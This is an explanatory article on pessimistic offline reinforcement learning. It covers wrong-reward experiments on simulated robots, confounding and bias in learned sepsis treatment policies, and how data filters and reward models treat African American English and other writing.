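Li and colleagues used five algorithms to train about 16,000 agents to control simulated robots. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and ATAC trains its value estimates to be unfavorable to the new policy while still fitting the data. CQL and IQL are popular with practitioners. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from recorded runs and doesn't explicitly maximize reward.

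The main tests used 15 locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, five for each of three robots, and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. Each reported score is the average of ten training runs, with 50 test episodes per run. The table gives ATAC's scores on five of the locomotion datasets, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-replay" data from many policies, and "medium-expert" data from a mediocre policy and an expert.

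| Robot and record | Record's average | Copying | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

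A hopper run ends when the robot falls. In the medium dataset, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so an agent that only avoids ending the run scores well. The agent also moves forward, presumably because the robot in the recorded runs stays upright by hopping forward.

The halfcheetah, a two-legged running robot, has no such advantage. Its runs all last 1,000 steps, however badly it moves, so staying inside the record doesn't separate good running from bad. On the medium record, the wrong rewards gave scores between 41.4 and 43.1, about the same as copying, while the true reward gave 51.2. On all the halfcheetah records except the expert one, wrong rewards at best roughly matched copying in most cases. One exception was the medium-expert record, where CQL scored 81.2 with zero rewards and 75.2 with the true ones.

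The table's comparison between true and wrong rewards also reflects a change in the data. Before training with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the entries in which the hopper or the two-legged walker fell. Otherwise, falling would have been inside the data's support, and an agent could have stayed within it by lying on the ground. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained agents with the true reward after deleting the falls. On the random hopper dataset, the deletion raised ATAC's score from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of the apparent advantage of a zero reward over the true one. On the medium hopper dataset, it raised the score only from 84.8 to 88.1.

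Removing falls from the data also matters for CQL, which did very badly on most of the walker datasets when the reward was wrong. On the medium dataset, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the data contained no falls. Removing the falls is therefore enough to explain the collapse, which Li and colleagues suspect came from unstable training.

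The results also depended on tuning. For each dataset and reward, the researchers tried up to four settings that affect an algorithm's pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. (The decision transformer had no such setting.) A designer who had only the wrong reward couldn't do this. The choice was also noisy because it relied on only two training runs per setting for the locomotion datasets and three for the robot-arm tasks. On one hopper dataset, the setting chosen for PSPI with random rewards averaged 101.1 during tuning but 58.8 in ten new runs. The experiments show that a wrong reward can produce good behavior, but they don't give a reliable way to get it without knowing the true goal.

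In the robot-arm tasks, each dataset contained 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs with random noise added to its actions. The researchers then tested the agents on new goals. In peg insertion, copying succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one. In bin picking, copying succeeded 72% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 41% of the time with the true reward and 37% with the reversed one, so the wrong reward was not the main problem there.

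These records had a positive bias partly because Li and colleagues marked success as a final state in which the agent could stay forever, like the key in the grid. In the original Meta-World environment, every run lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and they note that such data generally have no positive bias.

### More varied data made the reward matter more

Researchers usually want a dataset to cover as many situations and actions as possible. Broader coverage can help the agent learn better policies when the reward is correct, but when the reward is wrong, it also gives the agent more bad policies to choose from within the dataset's support.

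The medium-replay hopper dataset shows both effects. Its many policies stay upright in different ways, some much better than others. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5, compared with 84.8 on the medium dataset. With wrong rewards, it scored between 48.1 and 77.2, compared with more than 91 on the medium dataset. On the medium-expert halfcheetah dataset, which contains full-length runs with scores from 0 to nearly 100, ATAC scored below both copying and the dataset's average with all three wrong rewards.

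Li and colleagues propose a measure of how much a record guides an agent without help from the reward. They train agents with the three wrong rewards, measure each agent's return under the true reward and take the lowest:

data bias = best possible return / (best possible return − lowest return)

The bias is infinite if the lowest return equals or exceeds the estimate of the best possible return, and it is 1 if the lowest return is zero. If the best possible score is taken as 100, ATAC's results give a bias of about 11.8 for the hopper medium dataset, 1.9 for hopper medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah medium-expert.

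This measure depends on both the dataset and the algorithm. On the expert hopper dataset, it is infinite for ATAC, whose lowest score was 110.7, but about 1.0 for CQL, whose lowest was 0.7. It can also overstate the bias, because it is calculated from only three wrong rewards, while the theorem's definition covers every reward in a chosen class. Calculating it requires the true reward, so designers can't use it to find out whether they could do without one.

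The measure is more useful for checking benchmarks. An algorithm's high score doesn't show that it can pursue a goal if it also scores well with meaningless rewards. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing with wrong rewards, and some later researchers have considered the problem when choosing data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the test with zero, random and reversed rewards on its own datasets, to check that the true reward made a difference. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chose that paper's Meta-World datasets because agents can't learn the tasks from random or constant rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoided D4RL for most of its tests and used a different set of simulated control tasks.

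These later works support the view that the effect depends on the dataset, since it appears in some Meta-World datasets but not others, though they are not independent tests of the theorem. The original experiments did not cover image data or algorithms that learn a model of the environment, and the theory does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the recorded data.

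### Deleting unsafe steps

If an agent avoids whatever is missing from its dataset, people can influence its behavior by deleting data. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that assigns a cost to unsafe behavior by simulated robots. They deleted every recorded step with a cost above zero, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without giving either algorithm any information about costs.

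For comparison, Li and colleagues took the best specialized safety algorithm for each task from an earlier study. Those algorithms were given the full record, including the costs, and the limit on total cost. ATAC stayed within the limit on nine of the 16 tasks (including one where its rounded cost equaled the limit), PSPI on six and the best specialized algorithms on seven. The filtered agents did worst on the four circling tasks, where ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit. The specialized algorithms also exceeded the limit on three of those tasks, but by less. The results come from three training runs per task, and Li and colleagues describe them as preliminary.

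Deleting the unsafe steps from the data discouraged the agents from taking such steps, although nothing in the reward did. The agents were still not perfectly safe, even though every step they learned from had a cost of zero. The theorem guarantees safety with high probability only if the remaining data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. If the deletions leave a gap in every possible route, the agent has to go outside the data at some point, and the guarantee no longer applies.

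Filtering also depends on somebody recognizing what is unsafe. If a hospital deleted every entry with a missing field, it could make a harmless treatment as unfamiliar as a dangerous one. The algorithm could not tell an accidental deletion from a deliberate one.

Li and colleagues see a possible benefit where collecting bad examples would be unethical. For example, a medical system might learn to avoid harming patients without data from patients who were harmed. They tested this only on simulated robots.

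### When the record favors the wrong behavior

The same mechanism can work against the designers. Li and colleagues warn that if the bias in a dataset conflicts with what the user wants, an agent may behave badly even with the correct reward.

Suppose a hospital stops recording patients when they recover and go home. Patients who stayed ill would then have the longest records. An algorithm that gave the lowest possible value to anything after the end of a record would treat discharge as the grid agent treated lava. If that value were low enough, it would outweigh a correct reward for recovery, and the algorithm would favor treatments that kept patients in the hospital. To prevent this, designers would have to mark recovery as a good ending, as Li and colleagues did for success in the robot-arm tasks.

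A correct reward also can't make a strongly pessimistic system choose a treatment that no doctor in the record used. Li and colleagues expect pessimistic systems to pick up gender and racial biases in data for the same reason. They caution that relabeling the data with a different reward would not easily remove these biases, and they recommend that dataset publishers explain how they collected and cleaned their data.

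## Does caution detect mistakes that are common in the data?

A penalty for scarce data can't correct a mistake that appears often in the data. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients who took drug A, and a scoring flaw adds 0.2 to each of their outcomes. The drug's true value is 0.5, but its recorded average is 0.7. If the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of patients, it is 0.01, and the drug's lower bound is 0.69. Drug B also has 10,000 patients, but its scores are accurate and average 0.6, so its lower bound is 0.59 and a pessimistic optimizer picks A, even though B is the better drug.

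The margin covers only random error. A systematic error pushes every score in the same direction, so averaging more scores doesn't reduce it. The guarantee for pessimistic choices applies only when every true value lies within one margin of its estimate, but drug A's true value lies twenty margins away. A stronger penalty wouldn't help, because the drugs have equal counts and their scores would fall by the same amount.

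More data can make the outcome worse. With 82 patients or fewer, A's margin would be wide enough to put B ahead, but with 83 or more, A ranks above B. The protection at low counts is a coincidence, since the same margin would also lower the ranking of a drug with accurate scores. A KL penalty doesn't detect the error either. If doctors usually chose A, a model of their choices gives A a high probability, so the penalty for always choosing it is small.

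### A poor habit, a wrong score and a missing reason

Caution works much better against some common mistakes than others. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 9,500 patients out of habit and drug B to 500, and the hospital measured every outcome correctly. The average outcome is 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B, with lower bounds of 0.59 and 0.66, so a pessimistic optimizer chooses B despite the doctors' habit. A KL penalty may preserve more of the habit. With β at 0.1, B's probability rises only from 5% to about 13%.

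If the scores themselves are wrong, as in the example with the extra 0.2, the optimizer has no accurate outcomes that would show the habit is a mistake. The error might come from a faulty instrument, a rater's prejudice or a measure that leaves out a side effect.

A record can also mislead even when every entry is accurate. Confounding occurs when something influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and the analysis doesn't account for it. Suppose 10,000 patients look alike in the record, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them are severely ill. The doctors treat most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones. The treatment raises survival by 10 percentage points for both severe and mild cases.

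| Patients | Number treated | Survival if treated | Number untreated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1,000 | 95% | 4,000 | 85% |
| Severe | 4,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 50% |
| All, as recorded | 5,000 | **67%** | 5,000 | **78%** |

The program has only the data in the last row, where treatment appears to lower survival by 11 points. Each average has a margin of about 1.4 points, which is too small to account for that difference, so a pessimistic optimizer would withhold the treatment. Data from ten times as many patients would narrow the margins, but the answer would still be wrong. The hospital would have to record how ill each patient was to correct the error.

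Researchers have tried to reduce this error without seeing the hidden factor. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates an intensive care unit in which doctors treat high-risk patients more aggressively than low-risk patients with the same recorded condition. Correcting for the hidden risk using recorded signals related to it made predictions of patients' progress more accurate from the second time step on.

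Another approach is to build in a margin for confounding. In *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), the method lets designers set how strong a hidden influence to allow for. In a sepsis treatment simulator, ignoring confounding gave inaccurate value estimates, especially for diabetic patients. For non-diabetic patients, allowing for it made the estimates too low, but the resulting policies came close to the oracle policy used as a benchmark. Pessimism can therefore cover a systematic error if somebody sets a limit on the error's size, which can't be worked out from the number of entries in the record.

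### Ratings that keep the right order

Biased scores cause trouble even if they rank the options correctly. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analyzed learning from human ratings. A contextual bandit is a problem in which each situation calls for a single choice, with no later steps. The learner treats a person's rating of an option as its reward. The analysis assumes that:

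- The situations and options form a finite list, and each combination has a fixed true value.
- The rater's bias may stretch or compress the scale, within limits, but a better option always gets a higher rating on average.
- Random variation is symmetric around that average, although it can include more extreme errors than an ordinary bell curve.

In the main example, true values run from 0 to 1, and each option's average rating is the square of its true value. Options with true values of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, so random variation hides it more easily.

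Ji and colleagues prove that this bias slows learning even if every option appears equally often in the data. Options with equal coverage get about the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't change their order. For any large enough number of ratings n, there is a problem in which the expected loss is at least a constant times 1/n^(1/4), whatever penalty the learner uses. At that rate, halving the loss takes sixteen times as many ratings, instead of the usual four, though the loss still approaches zero.

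Bias is a bigger problem when it changes the order of the options, as it did for drugs A and B. Ji and colleagues point out that the learner then can't identify the best option, and they assume in their theorems that this doesn't happen.

When coverage is uneven, the usual penalty can also be too small for a rater who occasionally gives wildly wrong scores, because it depends on how many times an option was rated and the variance of the ratings. Ji and colleagues construct a case where a rarely rated option is selected often enough that the loss stays constant however large the dataset gets. A larger penalty restores convergence, but setting it requires knowing the distribution of the rater's errors, which they consider unrealistic for human feedback.

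Asking people to compare options instead of rating them helps only if they are less biased when they compare. Ji and colleagues analyze a choice between two options where ratings and comparisons have the same bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings need fewer samples than comparisons as long as the standard deviation of the rating noise is at most 2. Since comparisons have worked well in practice, Ji and colleagues conclude that people are probably less biased when they compare.

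### What conservative training changed in sepsis care

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both of which can do harm. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that excessive fluid leads to overload in as many as two-thirds of sepsis patients. Much of the research on learned treatment policies uses MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012.

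In *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022) trained CQL on these records and compared it with physicians' choices and with ordinary deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without penalizing unfamiliar ones. CQL received 48 features of each patient's condition at four-hour intervals and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 15 if the patient survived the hospital stay and −15 if the patient died. Rewards during the stay reflected changes in organ failure and in lactate, which rises in the blood in sepsis. The penalty strength α was 0.1.

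The researchers divided patients by their SOFA score, a measure of organ failure. Physicians rarely gave vasopressors to patients with scores up to 15, and both programs also favored low doses for them. Above 15, physicians often gave high doses. CQL did too, and it matched the physicians better than ordinary Q-learning did. Kaushik and colleagues base this comparison on histograms of the chosen doses. They don't calculate a distance between the policies or estimate how many patients would survive under each, and they call for a quantitative evaluation before anyone uses the model.

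A penalty on novelty should produce this kind of improvement, because few patients had very high SOFA scores and ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions with little data. CQL's penalty counters this, but it also brings the policy closer to the physicians' choices, whether or not those choices were right. That similarity can reassure doctors that a program won't recommend something bizarre, but it isn't evidence that patients would benefit.

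Kaushik and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual dose matched the program's recommendation, and they took this as a sign that the model performs well. The same pattern could appear even if the dose had no effect on survival. Suppose a program recommended a moderate dose for everyone. Patients who received much more would tend to be the sickest, so many of them would die. Patients who received much less might include some whose doctors had stopped treatment because they were already dying. Mortality would therefore be higher both above and below the recommended dose.

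### Reasons that the records leave out

Liu and colleagues found confounding in the same database. They sorted patients' conditions during 21,189 intensive-care stays into 200 groups and trained a program to choose among 30 combinations of doses. When a group mixed sicker and healthier patients, the healthier ones had usually received less treatment and survived more often. The program then favored less treatment for the whole group, as in the table of mild and severe cases.

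To measure uncertainty, they retrained the program on 100 random resamplings of the patients. They found with 99% confidence that 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded actions were worse than the program's choice. Yet the program's estimated value for the clinicians' policy was not significantly different from its estimate for a policy of giving no vasopressors and as little fluid as possible. It is hard to believe that intensive care for sepsis achieves so little, so the second result is a reason to doubt the first. Liu and colleagues note that resampling can't detect biases in the data. They add that clinicians who have more information about their patients than the program has would probably get better outcomes, even if their policy has a lower estimated value.

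They reduced the problem by regrouping patients according to the features most closely related to treatment and outcome. Doses within each group were then more similar, although some mixing remained. The 69.9% figure comes from the program with these improved groups.

Doctors may also reduce treatment for reasons other than recovery. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) points out that doctors often withdraw vasopressors when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and that the records don't label those decisions. A program could therefore learn to reduce treatment when a patient's condition becomes desperate.

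They tested the models by setting every patient's lactate to 15 levels in turn and leaving the other measurements unchanged. Treatment guidelines call for more support as lactate rises, but an imitative model, a medical version of the decision transformer, reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then partly restored it at the extreme. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67. A second model increased treatment steadily, by about 10% in total, with a rank correlation of +1.00.

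The model that gave less support to sicker patients scored better on the usual evaluations. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the other model, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.29 versus 63.43. A developer who judged the models by how closely they matched the recorded doses would therefore have chosen it.

The second model's behavior can't be attributed to its CQL penalty. The model also ignores previous doses, so it can't just continue what the clinicians were doing. And it gives more weight to recorded actions that were unusual for the patient's condition, which is nearly the reverse of favoring familiar ones. Ren and Liao don't test these parts separately. Their audit measures agreement with guidelines, not survival, and the lactate results come from one training run per model. Comfort care is a plausible explanation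 for the first model's behavior, but they couldn't confirm it without labels in the data.

### Differences in treatment between groups of patients

Several studies have looked for differences in sepsis care that a learned policy could pick up, with mixed results:

- **Women and men.** Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, plotted treatment over time for 9,306 patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. Women generally received less vasopressor, while fluid amounts were mostly similar. They left a quantitative comparison to future work. *Sepsis Presentation, Interventions, and Outcome Differences Among Men and Women* (2025) compared 460,080 women with the same number of matched men. Women received fewer vasopressors and less of certain antibiotics, but had lower mortality at 30 days, 90 days and one year.
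- **Ethnic groups.** *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* (2023) found similar treatment and hospital mortality across groups in a database of more than 17,000 patients from many hospitals. In MIMIC-IV, *Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) reports that non-White patients received a median of 2,060 ml of fluid on their first day in intensive care, compared with 1,690 ml for White patients. The non-White patients also had slightly higher lactate, and the data don't include fluids given before admission to the unit.

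Pak, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) caution in *1014. Assessment of racial, ethnic, and sex-based disparities in time-to-antibiotics* that many earlier studies in this area had too few patients or adjusted for too few other factors.

A difference in treatment isn't necessarily a mistake. Women might have needed fewer vasopressors, or even more of them might have survived if they had received more. Their lower mortality doesn't show which is true, because the groups may differ in ways that the matching missed. A familiarity penalty doesn't show this either. Kaushik and colleagues included gender in their model's features, so CQL could learn separate patterns for women and men and treat both as familiar. They didn't report results by sex, so we don't know whether it did.

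Groups may also differ in what doctors measure. The preprint of *Potential source of bias in AI models* found that, after adjustment for other factors, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of getting a lactate test on the first day. The odds for Asian and Hispanic patients were close to those for White patients. Liu and colleagues' program filled in a missing measurement with the patient's last known value or, if there was none, the population average. Patients whom doctors tested less often would therefore look more average than they were. Wide margins are a further problem for groups with few patients in the data.

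### When a cautious learner can outperform the doctors

The guarantees for pessimistic methods imply that a cautious learner can still do better than the people in its record if the data cover the better actions well. Ji and colleagues note that the standard result also assumes rewards that are exact or have only well-behaved random noise. The example of the 9,500 habitual prescriptions meets both conditions.

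In practice, the scores must also rank the options in their true order, and the record must include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. A system that logs every input to its decisions can meet the last requirement, as can an experiment that assigns treatments at random. Intensive-care records are unlikely to misreport a death, and doctors vary enough to try many treatments, but much of what they notice at the bedside never enters the database. The good results with wrong rewards on simulated robots don't remove these requirements, because they depended on datasets in which bad behavior led to situations outside the record, while the misleading cases here are well inside it.

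In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) report policies that appear to outperform clinicians. They used a method that excludes any action whose estimated probability under the clinicians' policy falls below a threshold. The clinicians scored 94.09 on 18,377 intensive-care stays, where survival counts as 100 and death as 0. Sun and Tang estimated the value of 32 learned policies in two ways, and 45 of the 64 estimates were at least as high as the clinicians' score.

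Individual estimates rest on little data. One typical policy scored 94.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 92.53 to 96.73, which includes the clinicians' score. Evaluating a new policy on old records gives the most weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy. For this policy, the effective sample size was about 162 patients, from a test set of roughly 2,750. The weighting also relies on the records containing everything that influenced the clinicians' choices. Sun and Tang note that the learned policies' doses differed substantially from the clinicians', which may limit the policies' usefulness, and they call for stronger clinical validation.

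The same doubt applies to OVISS, a prominent study in which Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin. Doctors often add this vasopressor to the standard drug, norepinephrine. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) review OVISS as a case study for clinicians in *ABC’S of AI*. The study included more than 14,000 patients, and Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the policy on three other datasets. They projected that following it would have reduced the odds of death by 19%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 27%.

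Murray and colleagues point out that the model lacked important information, such as which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control. According to the study's sensitivity analysis, an unrecorded variable could explain the whole benefit if it were associated with both vasopressin use and the outcome by a factor of 1.46. The confidence interval excludes zero benefit, but it doesn't account for such a variable.

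Randomized trials suggest a more modest benefit. A meta-analysis that Murray and colleagues cite found a 5% lower risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs, with an interval from 13% lower to 4% higher. The trials mostly tested whether to give vasopressin, while OVISS examined when to start it, so the results don't directly conflict. Timing or the choice of patients could matter. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* (2026) describes a trial of 778 patients that found no survival benefit overall, but among those with less severe shock, 90-day mortality was 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% without it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, also describe trials in which no strategy was clearly better and observational data that suggest the effect depends on severity.

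Researchers can test a method of analyzing patient records on questions that trials have already answered. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) does this for albumin, a protein that doctors sometimes add to intravenous fluids. It uses MIMIC-IV to imitate a trial and compares the biases that different analytical choices introduce. Passing such a test makes a method more credible, but the hidden influences may be different for another treatment.

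The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a new study in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that can directly test when to start vasopressin. Each hospital switches between two strategies in a randomized sequence: starting vasopressin while the dose of other vasopressors is low, or waiting until that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Doctors can still depart from the strategy for an individual patient, but the strategy depends on the hospital and the date, not on how sick the patient looks. Data from this trial would let a pessimistic learner compare the two strategies without mistaking the severity of illness for an effect of treatment.

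## Whose language and whose cases count as familiar?

Hospitals keep more records of some patients than of others, and the training text for language models contains more of some people's writing than of others'. Developers usually start with a large crawl of the web and remove what looks like junk. Many use a quality filter, a program that scores each page, and keep the pages that score high.

A quality filter helps determine what goes into the reference dataset, and so which outputs a reference policy fitted to it makes probable. Many filters score a page by how closely it resembles examples that developers picked, which is a simple measure of familiarity. If that measure is skewed, a pessimistic optimizer that relied on a similar one could inherit the skew.

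### Student newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They trained a classifier to tell positive examples from negative ones by their words and short phrases. The positive examples came in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. The negative examples were a random sample of the web. A page's quality score is the classifier's estimated probability that the page belongs with the positive examples.

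They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These articles are all amateur writing of roughly the same kind, and the researchers could match the schools to census data. For 968 schools they estimated how the average score varied with the school and its surroundings. With the other factors held constant, each of these differences went with a score about one percentage point higher:

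- 14 percentage points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree
- twice the median home value
- four times as many students

These effects are small, but they add up. For example, one school might be in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees, and another in an entirely rural county where 20% do. If the urban school has four times as many students and homes near it cost four times as much, the estimates imply a gap of about 12 points between the two schools.

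All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location is a poor guide to its score. In addition, the census data describe neighborhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles, and every school in the sample used the same website template. The study shows a tendency in one kind of writing, and the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

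Subject and style had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored about 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. A short first-person piece about the cafeteria would therefore tend to score badly even if it was well written.

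The filter's scores seem to have little to do with what people would recognize as quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between its scores for reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the exam question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. An optimizer that used this score to measure familiarity would treat a false news story as familiar and a prizewinning play as unfamiliar.

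### What happens when the reference text changes

The high scores for news and politics make sense if the reference text is full of news. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly by running ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites. They inferred each site's topic and location from its "about" page and, for personal sites, the creator's occupation or other social role. Four of the filters were classifiers like GPT-3's that differed only in their positive examples.

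The table shows what happens to pages by people in different roles when a developer keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of all pages, or removes only the lowest-scoring 10%. If role made no difference, every figure would be about 10%.

| Reference text | Role kept most often | Role removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
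| Web pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |

Using Reddit links as the reference text had the effect of keeping the pages of game developers, though the people who chose the links probably didn't intend this. The classifiers filter partly by topic, and topics are tied to occupations.

The skew doesn't always favor the powerful. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its economic output. Nearly all the filters removed organizations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even within the same topic, although the researchers had expected organizations, which can afford editors, to do better.

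Which topics count as familiar depends on the scoring formula as well as the reference text. One filter used Wikipedia pages as the positive examples for a classifier. Another trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and scored pages by how well the model predicted them. The two filters' scores for different topics had a correlation of only 0.38, so two developers who both use Wikipedia as the standard could still disagree about which topics are familiar.

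Four of the remaining filters detect English. These tended to give lower scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers accounted for topic and length, and one removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language. In others, the names of products, people or places led the filter to label English text as foreign. The study probably misses the worst cases, because every page in it had already passed one test for English.

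### African American English in training data

African American English, which some researchers call African American Language, is a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules. For example, a speaker can leave out "is" and say "he at home."

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American English in 12 large collections of training text. Depending on the collection, an automatic classifier labeled between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents as African American English. The lowest share was in a collection filtered strictly for educational content, and the highest was in one with relatively little filtering. Even these figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample of the labeled documents from one collection found features of the dialect in fewer than half.

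One common filtering step removes any document that contains a word on a banned list. In C4, a widely used collection of web text, this step removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labeled as African American English. Some of the removed documents were offensive or repeated stereotypes, so the step partly did what its designers intended.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American English and in mainstream English, the variety usually treated as standard in the United States. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English documents. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is mostly in mainstream English. The mainstream documents were also longer on average, and the student newspaper study suggests length alone can raise a score.

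Counting the documents that survive can overstate how well a dialect is covered. Native speakers found features of African American English in some C4 documents, but judged 51% of those documents unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of that 51% didn't appear to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing. About 12% of the documents labeled as African American English overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. A reference policy fitted to this text could give a high probability to imitations of the dialect and a low one to the way its speakers actually talk.

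### How improbable a dialect can be

Elle (2026) measured this more directly in *The Dialect Tax* by giving nine pretrained language models the same reasoning problems in mainstream and African American English.

The African American English was harder for all nine models to predict. The average gap was about 0.56 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), which means the models typically assigned each token of the mainstream version about 1.75 times the probability they assigned each token of the African American English version.

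If the same gap per token held across a 20-token reply, the mainstream version would be about 73,000 times as probable as the version in African American English. Under a KL penalty with β at 0.5, the less probable version would need a reward 5.6 higher to become equally likely, which is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. This only illustrates the scale, because Elle measured questions rather than replies, and a question in African American English would probably make a reply in the same dialect more likely.

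Elle also compared the two versions using an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. On a scale where identical texts score 1, tweets in African American English and their mainstream rewrites had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. A penalty based on those lists would treat the two versions as nearly the same option, so evidence about one would count for the other, whereas a KL penalty would treat them as far apart.

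### What reward models score highly

Reward models supply the score that an optimizer tries to raise, though they are not pessimistic optimizers themselves. A reward model trained on different people's ratings might give different scores, and its scores can be less reliable for some people's language than for others'.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American English, then checked how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above an answer containing a PIN, but reversed that ranking when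 the rules removed "is" from the question.

All 17 models also gave the original texts higher scores than the rewritten ones. But the rewriting rules can produce sentences nobody would write. In an earlier check of one set of these rules, linguistics students who speak the dialect rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues therefore tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. But these texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they didn't look much like the answers reward models normally score.

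Elle's results are also mixed. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a question written in mainstream English and in African American English. On average, the answer scored higher after the mainstream version for algorithm problems, and higher after the African American English version for logic and planning problems. Math problems showed no significant difference. All the effects were small, so they don't support the idea that reward models uniformly penalize African American English.

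The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because of how reward models learn. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every answer for one prompt would leave those comparisons unchanged, so scores for different prompts need not be on the same scale. Elle compared scores across prompts. Some of the differences could be shifts of this kind, which would not affect an optimizer that only compares answers to the same prompt.

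Mire and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by keeping a prompt in African American English fixed and changing only the dialect of the answer. All 17 models scored the mainstream answer higher, though this test again relied on rewriting by rule. An optimizer trained on those scores would tend to reply in mainstream English. Some users may want that, since a study cited by Mire and colleagues found that speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. It is harder to defend misjudging which answer is better because of how somebody phrased the question.

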